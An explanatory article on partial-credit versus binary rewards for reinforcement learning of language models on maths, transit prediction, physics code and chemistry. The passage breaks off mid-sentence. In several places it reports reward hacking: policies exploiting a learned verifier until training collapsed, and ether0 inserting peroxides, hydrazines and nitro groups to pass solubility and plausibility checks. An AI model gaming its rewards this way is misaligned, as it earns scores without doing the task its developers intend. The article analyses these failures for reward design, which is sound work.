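# Partial-credit rewards for training language models on scientific reasoning and multi-step planning

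## What is a verifiable reward, and what does all-or-nothing grading lose?

In reinforcement learning, a system does something, receives a score for it, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after the model has learned to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Much of this later training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a piece of code that must pass a set of tests. The score is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which is called a binary reward. Partial credit instead gives an intermediate score to an answer that is partly correct or close to correct.

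A verifiable reward is a training score that comes from a check of this sort, and the verifier is the program or model that performs the check. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguishes three kinds of check: comparison with a known answer, execution of the code the model wrote, and constraints on the output, such as a required format. Verifiable rewards need not be binary, although Mroueh treats them all that way. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, counts the F1 score among the usable checks. A program can compute this score, which measures the overlap between an answer and a reference on a scale from 0 to 1.

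### How the training works

A language model asked the same question eight times will usually write eight different answers, because it draws each word at random according to probabilities it has learned. Researchers call the model the policy, meaning a probability distribution over everything it might write. Each complete answer the policy writes during training is an attempt, or rollout.

In each training step, the model makes several attempts at each of many problems, and the verifier scores them. For each attempt, an optimizer, the routine that adjusts the model's internal numbers, calculates which small adjustment would make that text more probable. It moves the numbers in that direction if the attempt scored above average and in the opposite direction if it scored below. The next step repeats the process with the updated model.

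The model is not given a correct solution in this loop. It learns only from the contrast between its own attempts, by imitating those that succeed and moving away from those that fail. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the model has no contrast to learn from when all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed.

Most systems use an outcome reward, which scores only the final result and applies the same signal to every word of the attempt. When a model reasons badly but guesses the right answer, training therefore reinforces the bad reasoning. A process reward scores intermediate steps instead. Researchers proposed it partly because, as *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes, a verifier that checks only the outcome rewards a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning.

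### From scores to updates

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used method for turning scores into adjustments. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. If a group has scores R₁, R₂ and so on, the advantage of attempt *i* is

A*ᵢ* = (R*ᵢ* − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their mean. Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the update is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

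If a task has five requirements and none of the eight attempts in a group meets all five, a binary reward gives every attempt a 0. Every score then equals the mean, so the advantage formula gives 0 divided by 0. Software avoids this by adding a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage 0. The model learns nothing from this problem on this step, though the eight attempts took as much compute to generate as any others.

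Now suppose the verifier awards 0.2 for each requirement met, and the scores are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. The mean is 0.3. The average squared distance from the mean is 0.05, so the standard deviation, which is the square root of that, is about 0.22.

| Score (two attempts each) | Distance from mean of 0.3 | Advantage | Score divided by ten | Distance from mean of 0.03 | Advantage |
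|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.03 | −1.34 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.45 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.45 |
| 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.45 | 0.04 | +0.01 | +0.45 |
| 0.6 | +0.3 | +1.34 | 0.06 | +0.03 | +1.34 |

Training now makes the attempts that met three requirements more likely and the ones that met none less likely. Binary grading missed this difference because it scored all eight attempts as failures.

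The right-hand half of the table repeats the calculation with every score divided by ten. The advantages stay the same because the distances and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommender systems, states that, in general, multiplying all the scores in a group by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the advantages unchanged. The small constant in the denominator has only a slight effect. With the 0.00001 that Mroueh adds to the variance in one set of plots, dividing the scores by ten lowers the largest advantage from 1.34 to 1.33.

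So making the rewards for partial success very small doesn't make their effects small when a group contains no full success. Seven scores of 0 and one of 0.01 produce the same advantages as seven failures and one complete solution, about +2.65 for the one nonzero score and −0.38 for the rest. The best wrong answers in the table have an advantage of +1.34, which is larger than the advantage of exactly 1 that a fully correct answer gets in a binary group where half the attempts succeed.

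Binary rewards limit this effect. In a group of eight that mixes zeros and ones, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division magnifies one problem's scores at most about 1.5 times as much as another's. Partial credit removes that limit because two wrong answers may differ by a hundredth of a point or less.

The magnification does harm if the small differences are noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of a GRPO update. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so problems with nearly equal scores give the least reliable updates. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) offers some experimental support. It compared training with and without dividing by the standard deviation. On open-ended requests, where a learned model supplied finely graded but noisy scores, dropping the division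 raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another language model compares answers, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On mathematics with binary rewards, it made little difference.

Liu, Chen and colleagues had already proposed a version of GRPO without the division in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). Their concern was instead that the division gives extra weight to problems the policy almost always or almost never solves. But removing it also lets the advantages keep the scale of the scores. Those in the table would be ±0.3 and ±0.1, and dividing every score by ten would make them ten times smaller.

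### How often a hard problem teaches anything

How much training signal binary grading loses depends on how often the policy finds a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a group of eight contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸. For *p* = 0.01 this is 7.7%, or about one group in thirteen. For *p* = 0.001 it is 0.8%, or one group in 125, so the model writes about a thousand attempts for each group that provides any signal. Doubling the group to sixteen raises the two figures to 15% and 1.6% but takes twice the compute. Liu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has no signal from which to improve if the policy never succeeds, so in that case no group size helps.

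A reward is sparse if it is zero for almost all outputs, and dense if it distinguishes among many imperfect outputs. How sparse a binary reward is depends on the model and the problems. Bay and Yearick calculated this for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with published results from 64 attempts at each by Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. They found that 44% of the problems would give no update with groups of eight attempts, and 17% would give none with groups of 64.

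Partial credit could not recover all of that, because the figure includes groups in which every attempt is correct. Llama-3.1-8B solved 7.2% of the problems on all 64 attempts and failed 4.0% on all 64. When Bay and Yearick simulated a training run, the share of groups without a signal rose over time because the simulated policy mastered more problems. The loss that partial credit could reduce is on hard problems, where every attempt fails but the failures differ in quality.

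A developer who keeps seeing groups of zeros can also choose easier problems or use a supervised warm start, training the model on worked examples before reinforcement learning begins. Verma recommends trying the warm start first, then partial credit if the reward stays at zero. Adding intermediate rewards to guide learning, known as reward shaping, can mislead a model as well as help it. Once a model starts to exploit a reward made of several parts, Verma advises gating the reward so that the verifier gives no credit for the other parts until the answer is correct.

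### Why many developers keep to 0 and 1

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled GURU, a collection of about 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and the simulation of computer programs. They used a binary reward rather than partial credit in all six domains. They wanted rewards that were fully automatic, low in noise and suited to each domain. A program earns 1 only if it passes every test case. In a zebra puzzle, where the solver must deduce which attributes belong to which object, every element of the answer must match. GURU's puzzles have at least ten objects and five attributes, and a solution with one mistake earns the same reward as a blank answer. Because answers to science questions can take many forms, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters checks whether the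 response agrees with the reference answer, and it also returns only 0 or 1.

One argument for such strictness is that the score has a clear meaning. The average of a binary reward is the success rate, so a rising training score means that the verifier is accepting more of the model's answers as correct. Under partial credit, an average of 0.3 could mean that the model solves three problems in ten, or that it solves none and gets each one three-tenths right.

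All-or-nothing grading also avoids some noise. Comparison with a known answer gives the same verdict every time, and a scale with two values has no tiny score differences for GRPO to magnify. A wrong verdict still does damage, and more than a slightly wrong partial score would in a group whose scores vary widely.

Each partial reward also gives a policy one more thing to exploit. Any training score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the developer's goal, and a policy that scores well on it without achieving that goal is reward hacking. The training of DeepCoder, a coding model with 14 billion parameters, rewarded only programs that passed all the sampled tests within a time limit. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, this kept the model from printing memorized answers to public tests, or from handling simple edge cases without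 solving the problem. A separate reward for each passed test would have given credit for both.

This last argument is weaker when the verifier is a language model. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) studied a trained 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that had done well on fixed test data. During reinforcement learning, the policy learned to exploit it, answer quality as judged by the stronger model GPT-4o fell steeply, and training eventually collapsed. Hacking also appeared in training on WebInstruct-Verified, the dataset that supplies GURU's science questions. GURU uses a different verifier of the same size, so the result does not apply directly, but it is a reason to trust GURU's science scores less than its code scores.

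Cheng and colleagues trained two GURU models with binary rewards, and both outperformed the best comparable open models on average over 17 benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.3%, against 35.4% for its best rival, and the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 54.2%, against 47.5%. The smaller model also scored 39.4 on the zebra-puzzle benchmark, which gives credit in proportion to correctness, while its three rivals scored 1 or less. All-or-nothing training therefore produced a high score on a test that gives partial credit, although the GURU model had practised the puzzles and its rivals had trained mainly on mathematics and science.

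The study did not compare binary rewards with partial credit, so it is not evidence that binary rewards are better. Its data filtering also removed much of the disadvantage of binary grading before training began. Cheng and colleagues ran a strong model sixteen times on each candidate problem and discarded every problem it never solved, reasoning that such problems are often ambiguous, mislabelled or unsuitable. They also dropped problems that a weak model solved at least fifteen times out of sixteen. These steps, along with removing duplicates and other filtering, cut the candidates from about 685,000 to 92,000. This is a sensible way to build a training set, but it does not help someone who wants a model to learn problems that no model yet solves.

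Partial credit has most to offer on those problems, but what counts as "partly right" differs among them. A numerical prediction can be off by 1% or by a factor of a thousand, and a proposed molecule can resemble the right one closely or not at all, so the verifier needs a measure of closeness. A plan can fail one step before its goal, or take forty steps to reach it when ten would do, and a binary reward for success neither credits the progress nor penalizes the extra steps. Scientific arguments are even harder to grade, because a verifier can confirm the conclusion without checking the reasoning. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured that gap for the rules that decide which actions a software system allows. A program can work out the exact correct explanation for those rules, whereas most scientific arguments have no exact explanation to compare with. Even there, a verifier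 that checked only outcomes did no better than chance at ranking a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one.

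## How can a numerical result be graded by how close it is?

The simplest way to allow for small errors in a number is for the verifier to accept any answer whose error is below a fixed tolerance δ and reject the rest. If δ is 10 minutes for a predicted train delay, a prediction that is 9.9 minutes off gets a reward of 1, the same as a perfect prediction, while one that is 10.1 minutes off gets 0, even though the 0.2-minute difference is negligible. The reward is still binary, so the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fall inside the tolerance or all fall outside it.

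### Scores that fall as the error grows

Fang, Zha and Di (2025), in *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, replaced the cliff with a slope. They trained language models to read New York transit alerts and predict how many minutes each disruption would last. For an error of *e* minutes, the score is

score = 1 − (*e*/δ)^α if *e* is less than δ, and 0 otherwise

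The score reaches 0 when the error equals δ, and α sets the shape of the curve. With α = 1, the score falls in a straight line as the error grows. With a larger α, it stays near 1 for longer and then drops more steeply. As α increases without limit, (*e*/δ)^α approaches 0 for every error smaller than δ, so the score approaches the binary test.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, used a different curve to train models that read values off charts with no printed numbers. They divide the error by the true value to get a relative error *d*, and set the tolerance at 2%:

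score = (1 − *d*/0.02)² if *d* is less than 0.02, and 0 otherwise

| Error as a share of the tolerance | Fixed tolerance | Transit score, α = 1 | Transit score, α = 2 | Chart score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues' formula is steepest for small errors and flattens near the limit, although they describe the curve as gentle for small errors and steeper near the limit. The reward falls by 0.44 points over the first quarter of the tolerance and by 0.06 over the last quarter, so the incentive for precision is strongest among answers that are already good. The transit score with α = 2 does fit their description.

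The transit study gives the better evidence on whether grading helps, because Fang and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with and without graded rewards. The tolerance was 30 minutes. They also tried the simplest graded reward, the negative of the error. The percentages below are calculated from the relative changes they report.

| Reward | Within 5 minutes | Within 10 minutes | Within 30 minutes |
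|---|---|---|---|
| Graded, α = 1 | 43.1% | 63.7% | 80.7% |
| Minus the error | 41.9% | 61.1% | 79.9% |
| Binary | 38.5% | 54.8% | 77.2% |

The last column shows that the model trained with the binary reward was worse even at predicting within 30 minutes, the only thing that reward measured. These runs used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that trains only on groups containing both acceptable and unacceptable attempts, so groups without any contrast can't fully explain the result. The ranking of attempts within a mixed group probably matters too.

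Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because the study lists what appears to be the same change of base model twice, with a 4.9% loss of five-minute accuracy in one entry and 0.9% in the other. The gap between using the graded score and using minus the error as the reward is within that range. The binary reward's 10.6% loss is well outside it, and the loss was 13.2% when GRPO replaced DAPO.

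The best language model run with graded rewards put 47.1% of its predictions within five minutes, against 34.9% for the best conventional regression model, but its average error was higher, at about 40 minutes against 31. Half the incidents lasted 13 minutes or less and the longest lasted more than two days, so a few huge misses dominate the average, and a score that is 0 beyond δ doesn't reward reducing a three-hour miss to two hours. This can't fully explain the higher average error, because training with minus the error as the reward, which does penalize huge misses, produced a slightly higher average error than the graded score.

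The chart study is weaker evidence. On questions where an answer within 2% counts as correct, its 7-billion-parameter model went from 58.3% to 61.9% after a supervised warm start and to 66.0% after GRPO. Zhang and colleagues ran no comparison with a binary reward, so grading by closeness may not have contributed to the gain. In their main comparison, the trained model scored 67.06%, but the base model scored 66.25% before this training when it answered directly instead of writing out its reasoning. The 3-billion-parameter model improved more clearly over its own direct answers, from 57.68% to 61.27%.

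Their 2% tolerance is also a questionable measure of human precision. They chose it because people's readings consistently fell within that margin in a preliminary study, but people scored only 78.6% on the benchmark itself, so more than a fifth of human answers fell outside the tolerance.

### When the right tolerance is itself uncertain

Nobody can say exactly why a chart reading should pass with a 1.9% error and fail with a 2.1% error. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues, 2026) derives a graded score from this uncertainty about where to set the cutoff. Its method, RLVP, does this in three steps.

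1. Write L for the error of a result and ε for the tolerance. If ε is known, the reward is binary: 1 if L ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.
2. Now suppose ε is unknown and has a probability distribution. The average of a quantity that can only be 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. The expected reward is therefore the probability that the tolerance is at least as large as the error, P(ε ≥ L).
3. If ε has an exponential distribution with mean T, this probability is exp(−L/T).

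So the expected reward of a binary test with an uncertain threshold is a smooth curve. With T = 0.1, errors of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 score 0.90, 0.37 and 0.007. Each time the error grows by T, the score is divided by about 2.7. Only a perfect result earns anything as T approaches 0, while every finite error scores close to 1 as T grows without limit.

The verifier returns the expected value directly instead of drawing a random tolerance, so uncertainty about the tolerance adds no noise to training. A score of 0.37 means the result would have a 37% chance of passing if the tolerance were drawn at random from the distribution, which partly answers the complaint that partial credit is hard to interpret.

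Cai and colleagues chose the exponential because, among distributions over positive numbers with a given mean, it assumes the least (it has the maximum entropy). They argue that the resulting score is more than a heuristic, but any score that falls from 1 towards 0 as the error grows corresponds to some distribution of tolerances. For example, if the tolerance is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and δ, the expected reward is 1 − L/δ, which is the transit score with α = 1. The chart score is the probability of passing two tests whose tolerances are drawn independently and evenly from 0 to 2%. The derivation explains what a graded score means, but developers need an experiment to choose between scores.

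### RLVP: programs that solve differential equations

Cai and colleagues used their score to train models that write programs for solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat or water depth vary over space and time. Most of these equations have no convenient exact solution, so a program computes approximate values on a grid. Two programs may both run without raising an error even though one is a thousand times less accurate than the other.

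The verifier runs each program on cases that the model has not seen and multiplies three numbers:

reward = V × exp(−L₁/0.05) × exp(−L₂/2)

V is a gate that equals 1 if the program runs, returns an array of the right shape and produces only finite numbers, and 0 otherwise. L₁ is the normalized difference between the program's solution and a reference solution. The accuracy factor is 0.82 when L₁ is 0.01, the threshold for success in the study's evaluations, and 0.14 when L₁ is 0.1.

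L₂ measures the physics by comparing residuals. A residual is the amount by which the two sides of the equation differ when a computed solution is put back in, and it isn't quite zero because a grid is only an approximation. L₂ is the difference between the program's residual and the reference solution's, divided by the reference solution's, so a program gains nothing by having a smaller residual than the reference.

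Multiplying the factors keeps a program from earning much credit for satisfying the heat equation alone. A program that returns zero everywhere satisfies the equation perfectly, whatever the starting temperatures were. Its residual is 0, so L₂ is 1 and the physics factor is 0.61. Adding the factors would reward this useless answer, but multiplying by an accuracy factor near zero removes almost all of the credit.

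Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, each on eight families of equation: one-dimensional advection (transport by a flow), Burgers' equation, diffusion with sorption, reaction–diffusion in one and in two dimensions, Darcy flow through porous material, shallow water, and the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. They started with supervised training on 2,048 examples, which drew on 71 standard numerical methods, and then used GRPO with eight attempts per problem.

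For the evaluation, each model wrote eight programs per equation. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single program, and pass@8 is the share of test cases that at least one of the eight programs solved. The evaluation also included ten equations that appeared in neither stage of training.

| Model size | Seen equations, pass@1: untrained → trained | Unseen equations, pass@1: warm start → full training | Unseen equations, pass@8: warm start → full training |
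|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.00 → 0.63 | 0.03 → 0.07 | 0.15 → 0.20 |
| 7B | 0.00 → 0.68 | 0.04 → 0.11 | 0.28 → 0.57 |
| 14B | 0.06 → 0.89 | 0.14 → 0.21 | 0.60 → 0.50 |

On the seen equations, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger general model from 2025, had a pass@1 of 0.24 without special training. The gains in that column combine the warm start with reinforcement learning, so the graded reward accounts for only part of them. On the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, the two smaller models still had a pass@1 of 0, while the largest reached 0.62.

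Transfer to new equations was uneven. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model could solve an equation combining advection, reaction and diffusion that the warm-started version could not, apparently by recombining methods it had learned for other equations. The 14B model got worse in some respects. Its pass@8 fell, and the typical error of its best programs rose from 0.0013 to 0.015. On two of the unseen equations, the warm-started model had solved every test case with at least one of its eight programs, but the fully trained model solved none of them.

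The experiment most relevant to partial credit compared the gate V alone with V multiplied by the accuracy factor as rewards for the 7B model.

| 7B model | Gate alone | Gate × accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen equations, pass@1 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Seen equations, pass@8 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Unseen equations, pass@1 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Unseen equations, pass@8 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The graded reward did better on every measure. But the binary baseline checks only that the program runs and returns finite numbers of the right shape, so a program with wildly wrong answers still gets full reward. The comparison therefore shows only that rewarding accuracy beats ignoring it. A fair test of graded against binary scoring would compare the accuracy factor with a second gate, such as 1 for an error of at most 0.01 and 0 otherwise, but Cai and colleagues don't report one. The results on unseen equations also rest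 on few programs. With eight programs for each of ten equations, or 80 in total, success rates of 0.10 and 0.03 amount to about eight successes and two or three successes.

It is unclear how much the physics factor contributes. With all three factors, the 7B model's pass@1 was 0.68 on seen equations and 0.11 on unseen ones, about the same as without the physics factor. Pass@8 on unseen equations was 0.57 with the factor and 0.33 without it, which may be a real benefit or a difference between runs.

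### Choosing the scale of the error

Every formula so far needs a way of measuring error, and the choice of measure can change which of two answers scores higher.

| Answer | Absolute error | Relative error | Logarithmic error (powers of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 110 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9 | 1 |

Absolute error suits quantities whose units matter directly, such as minutes spent waiting on a platform. Relative error suits quantities of very different sizes, because a 1% error counts the same for a bar of height 5 as for one of height 5,000. Relative error is undefined when the true value is 0, and it depends on where the scale has its zero. An error of one degree at 20 °C is 5% in Celsius but 0.3% in kelvin.

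Relative error is also asymmetric. For a positive quantity, an underestimate can never be more than 100% wrong, while an overestimate can be wrong by any percentage, so a model that is unsure of the order of magnitude does better by guessing low. Logarithmic error is the same size whether an answer is ten times too small or ten times too large. That makes it the natural choice for reaction rates or concentrations, which may span many powers of ten, but it works only for positive quantities.

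The width of the tolerance matters as much as the kind of error. If δ is too narrow, almost every attempt scores 0 and the reward is sparse again. If it is too wide, all the scores crowd together near 1. The crowding alone does no harm, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. What changes is which differences count. Here are four attempts at one transit prediction, scored with α = 1:

| Error in minutes | Score, δ = 10 | Advantage | Score, δ = 1,000 | Advantage |
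|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.85 | 0.999 | +0.58 |
| 2 | 0.8 | +0.57 | 0.998 | +0.58 |
| 3 | 0.7 | +0.28 | 0.997 | +0.57 |
| 500 | 0 | −1.70 | 0.5 | −1.73 |

With the wide tolerance, one wild guess accounts for nearly all the spread in scores, so the model learns almost nothing about the difference between one minute and three. Using the negative of the error as the score would give exactly the advantages in the last column, because the two scores differ only by a constant and a scaling factor.

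The exponential score behaves differently when it is too narrow, because it never quite reaches 0. At T = 0.05, the accuracy setting in RLVP, a solver with an error of 0.5 scores about 0.00005 and a solver with an error of 1 scores about 0.000000002. GRPO magnifies even this small gap. In a group with one solver of the first kind and seven of the second, the first gets an advantage of about 2.5 if the small constant in GRPO's denominator is 0.000001. Training then reinforces a solver with a 50% error almost as strongly as it would reinforce a single correct solver among seven failures. A larger constant would suppress the effect.

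In the transit study, widening the training tolerance from 10 to 30 minutes cut five-minute accuracy by 11.3% but reduced the average error by 2.9%. The right tolerance therefore depends on what the predictions are for. It should also be no narrower than the precision of the reference values allows. The transit reference values were uncertain because a language model had inferred each incident's end time from the alerts.

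A wide tolerance can reward a model for ignoring the question. Fang and colleagues included a baseline that always predicts the average duration in the training data, whatever the alert describes. Its prediction was within five minutes of the actual duration only 3.1% of the time, but within an hour 91.4% of the time. The best trained language model in their main comparison was within an hour 87.6% of the time, so a binary reward with a one-hour tolerance would have given the constant guess a higher average score.

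### When a close number is not a better answer

Grading by distance assumes that a smaller error means a better answer, which isn't true for many integer answers. The remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13 is 9, and an answer of 8 is no better than an answer of 2, even though it is closer. Even in counting problems, distance is a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning. Someone who does everything correctly except count each pair twice gets double the right answer, while a careless guess may miss by one.

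A relative tolerance can let a verifier accept wrong answers when the correct answer is a large integer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested an automatic checker for mathematical answers with numbers that were wrong by exactly one. The checker accepted none of them below 10,000 and all of them from 10,000 upwards, because an error of one part in ten thousand fell within its tolerance. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) classifies this kind of error as systematic, along with rewarding any output that contains a certain keyword. When the correct answer is an exact integer, the verifier should accept only that integer.

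Even where closeness is meaningful, a faulty method can produce nearly the right number. If a quantity grows by 3% a year for two years, adding the percentages gives 6%, while compounding them correctly gives 6.09%. The wrong method's relative error is 1.5%, so its answer passes a 2% tolerance and scores 0.86 on the exponential curve with T = 0.1. Rewarding that answer would train the model to use the wrong method more often.

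Verma lists this danger in a table of graded rewards, along with the ways in which others fail.

| Task | Graded reward | Same as the goal? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical answer | Closeness in value, or credit for steps | Sometimes | A wrong method lands near the number |
| Answering questions by searching | F1, the overlap with a reference answer | Partly | Overlapping words without an answer |
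| Locating an object in an image | Shared area of the predicted and true boxes, divided by their combined area | Essentially yes | Low |
| Code | Share of tests passed, or similarity to a reference change | Mixed | Passing weak tests, or imitating the reference |

Verma encountered the risk in the second row while training a search agent. The agent's F1 reward held steady at 0.50 even as the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. He recommends testing any reward on handmade good, bad and near-miss answers before training starts. For numerical tasks, the near misses should include some that come from a wrong method.

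Requiring other parts of an answer to be right before scoring its number can remove some undeserved credit. *World2VLM* (2026), which trains models to reason about movement through a scene, gives credit for the size of a movement only if the model has first named the right type and direction, so "turn left 30 degrees" earns no credit for its number when the answer is "turn right 30 degrees". A developer could likewise require the right units or sign before scoring a physical quantity.

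Varying the inputs is a stronger protection. Over thirty years, adding the percentages gives 90% growth while compounding gives 143%, so a verifier that tried both periods would expose the mistake. RLVP has this advantage because the model writes a program, which must reproduce a grid of values for starting conditions it has not seen. A wrong method is unlikely to do that by luck. When the answer is a single number for a single case, the verifier cannot test the method on other inputs.

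## How are molecules, reactions and biological predictions graded?

A verifier can grade a numerical answer by its difference from the correct value, but it needs another definition of closeness to give partial credit for a nearly correct molecular structure. Chemists have several, and the choice can change which of two wrong answers scores higher, or even whether an answer counts as wrong.

Language models usually write molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a line of text. Letters stand for atoms, atoms written side by side share a bond, and most hydrogen atoms are implied. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is a chain of two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom, so its SMILES string is CCO. Reading the chain from the other end gives OCC, which represents the same molecule.

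### Three measures of closeness

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. *COMO* (Lyu and Ke, 2026), a study of software that reads molecules from pictures, converts this distance into a similarity by dividing it by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1.

Tanimoto similarity compares the structures. Software breaks each molecule into small features, such as an atom together with its neighbours, and the list of features is the molecule's fingerprint. If two molecules have *a* and *b* features and share *c* of them, then

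Tanimoto similarity = *c* / (*a* + *b* − *c*)

The denominator is the number of distinct features across both lists, so the result ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists.

An exact-match test gives no partial credit. Software converts the model's molecule and the reference molecule to a canonical form, which is the same whichever atom the original notation started from, and checks whether the two match.

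The table compares four pairs of molecules. The fingerprint it uses lists each non-hydrogen atom with its number of attached hydrogens, then each of those atoms with its immediate neighbours. Ethanol and ethylamine each have six of these features and share three, so their Tanimoto similarity is 3 / (6 + 6 − 3) = 0.33.

| Pair | Same compound? | Edit similarity | Tanimoto similarity | Exact identity |
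|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCO and OCC (both ethanol) | Yes | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| CCO and COC (ethanol and dimethyl ether) | No | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 |
| CCO and CCN (ethanol and ethylamine) | No | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| The two mirror-image forms of alanine | No | 0.94 | 1 | 0 |

Edit similarity gives the incorrect answer ethylamine twice the score of a correct answer written backwards. Lyu and Ke first convert both strings to canonical form, which fixes the first row but not the third, where a one-letter change produces a different compound that still scores 0.67.

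Tanimoto similarity fails on the last row. Alanine is an amino acid whose two forms have the same atoms and bonds but are mirror images, like left and right hands. A fingerprint that records only which atoms are joined is the same for both forms, even though living things use one far more than the other. Some software can include handedness in the fingerprint, but a developer has to turn that option on. A fingerprint that records whether a feature occurs, but not how often, is also the same for chains of 12 and 13 carbon atoms.

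### ether0: mostly binary rewards for chemistry

One of the largest experiments in chemical reasoning made little use of graded similarity. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model, on 640,730 problems whose answers are molecules or reactions. The main problem types needed quite different checks.

| Task | Problems | What counts as correct |
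|---|---|---|
| Change a molecule's solubility | 115,977 | A predictive model puts the new solubility on target, and the molecule meets any other constraints |
| Complete a fragment of a SMILES string | 74,990 | The result is a valid molecule |
| Propose a molecule with a given formula and functional groups | 74,562 | The formula and groups are both right |
| Identify a natural compound from its formula and source organism | 74,164 | Tanimoto similarity to the true structure is at least 0.7 |
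| Propose a one-step synthesis | 67,252 | The ingredients are on sale, and a predictive model expects them to give the target |
| Predict the main product of a reaction | 61,205 | The structure is exactly right |
| Multiple-choice questions on smell, safety, drug absorption and other measured properties | About 16,000 | The chosen option is right |

Narayanan and colleagues calculated the reward by multiplying a format score by an accuracy score, each either 0 or 1. Even the compound-identification task, which measures similarity, was graded pass or fail, with a cutoff of 0.7. They chose a cutoff because the formula and the organism do not determine a unique structure, but as a result the accuracy figure for this task counts some wrong compounds as right.

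Narayanan and colleagues first trained seven specialist models on groups of related tasks, then trained a single model on all the tasks. Only the specialist for formulas, functional groups and compound identification could earn partial credit. It received 0.5 if its molecule had the right formula but failed another constraint. The final stage dropped this half credit. They ran no comparison without the half credit, so its effect is unknown.

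Narayanan and colleagues dealt with sparse rewards mainly in other ways. They first fine-tuned the model on 14,021 examples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, and kept examples with wrong answers because DeepSeek-R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many tasks. During reinforcement learning, they reused problems on which the model's recent attempts had received different rewards. Without this reuse, up to 90% of the groups of attempts in a batch could have identical rewards, which give the model nothing to learn from. In a test on reaction prediction, the share of groups with differing rewards stayed above 40% with reuse and fell to nearly 20% without it. Accuracy on unseen problems also rose faster with reuse.

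The finished model, ether0, was more accurate than both general models from early 2025 and models built for chemistry on every question type except multiple choice. It reached 70% on reaction prediction after 46,000 training examples. The Molecular Transformer, a specialised predictor trained on nearly 480,000 reactions, scored 64.1% on the same test. On multiple-choice questions, ether0 scored 50.1%, slightly below OpenAI's o1 at 52.2%.

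Some of ether0's lead on design tasks may come from the scoring. The test used the same plausibility check that ether0, unlike the other models, had been trained to satisfy.

The check was there because the policy had exploited earlier versions of the reward. When a problem asked for a certain number of oxygen atoms, the policy inserted peroxides, which contain two oxygen atoms bonded to each other and are often unstable. It added hydrazines, which contain two bonded nitrogen atoms and are often toxic, to raise predicted solubility. Narayanan and colleagues tried handwritten rules, machine-learning models and a standard score for drug-likeness, and found that all of them could be exploited in similar ways.

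The check that worked compares a proposed molecule with known ones. Narayanan and colleagues collected the ring structures in molecules that chemists had made, and the surroundings of each atom out to two bonds. A proposed molecule passes only if all its rings and atomic surroundings are in the collection. The check is conservative because it also rejects a sound molecule if one of its rings is missing from the collection.

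The policy then overused nitro groups, which are common in real molecules and so pass the check but are undesirable in drugs. Narayanan and colleagues removed answers with nitro groups, peroxides, hydrazines and several other features from most of the design examples they used to combine the specialists. In the last 50 of the 434 steps of final training, they also gave a bonus of 1 only to design answers that were both correct and free of these features.

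### COMO: changing only the similarity measure

The cleanest comparison of similarity measures comes from a narrower task. COMO takes a picture of a molecule, such as a drawing in a patent, and writes its SMILES string. Lyu and Ke scored each candidate string with

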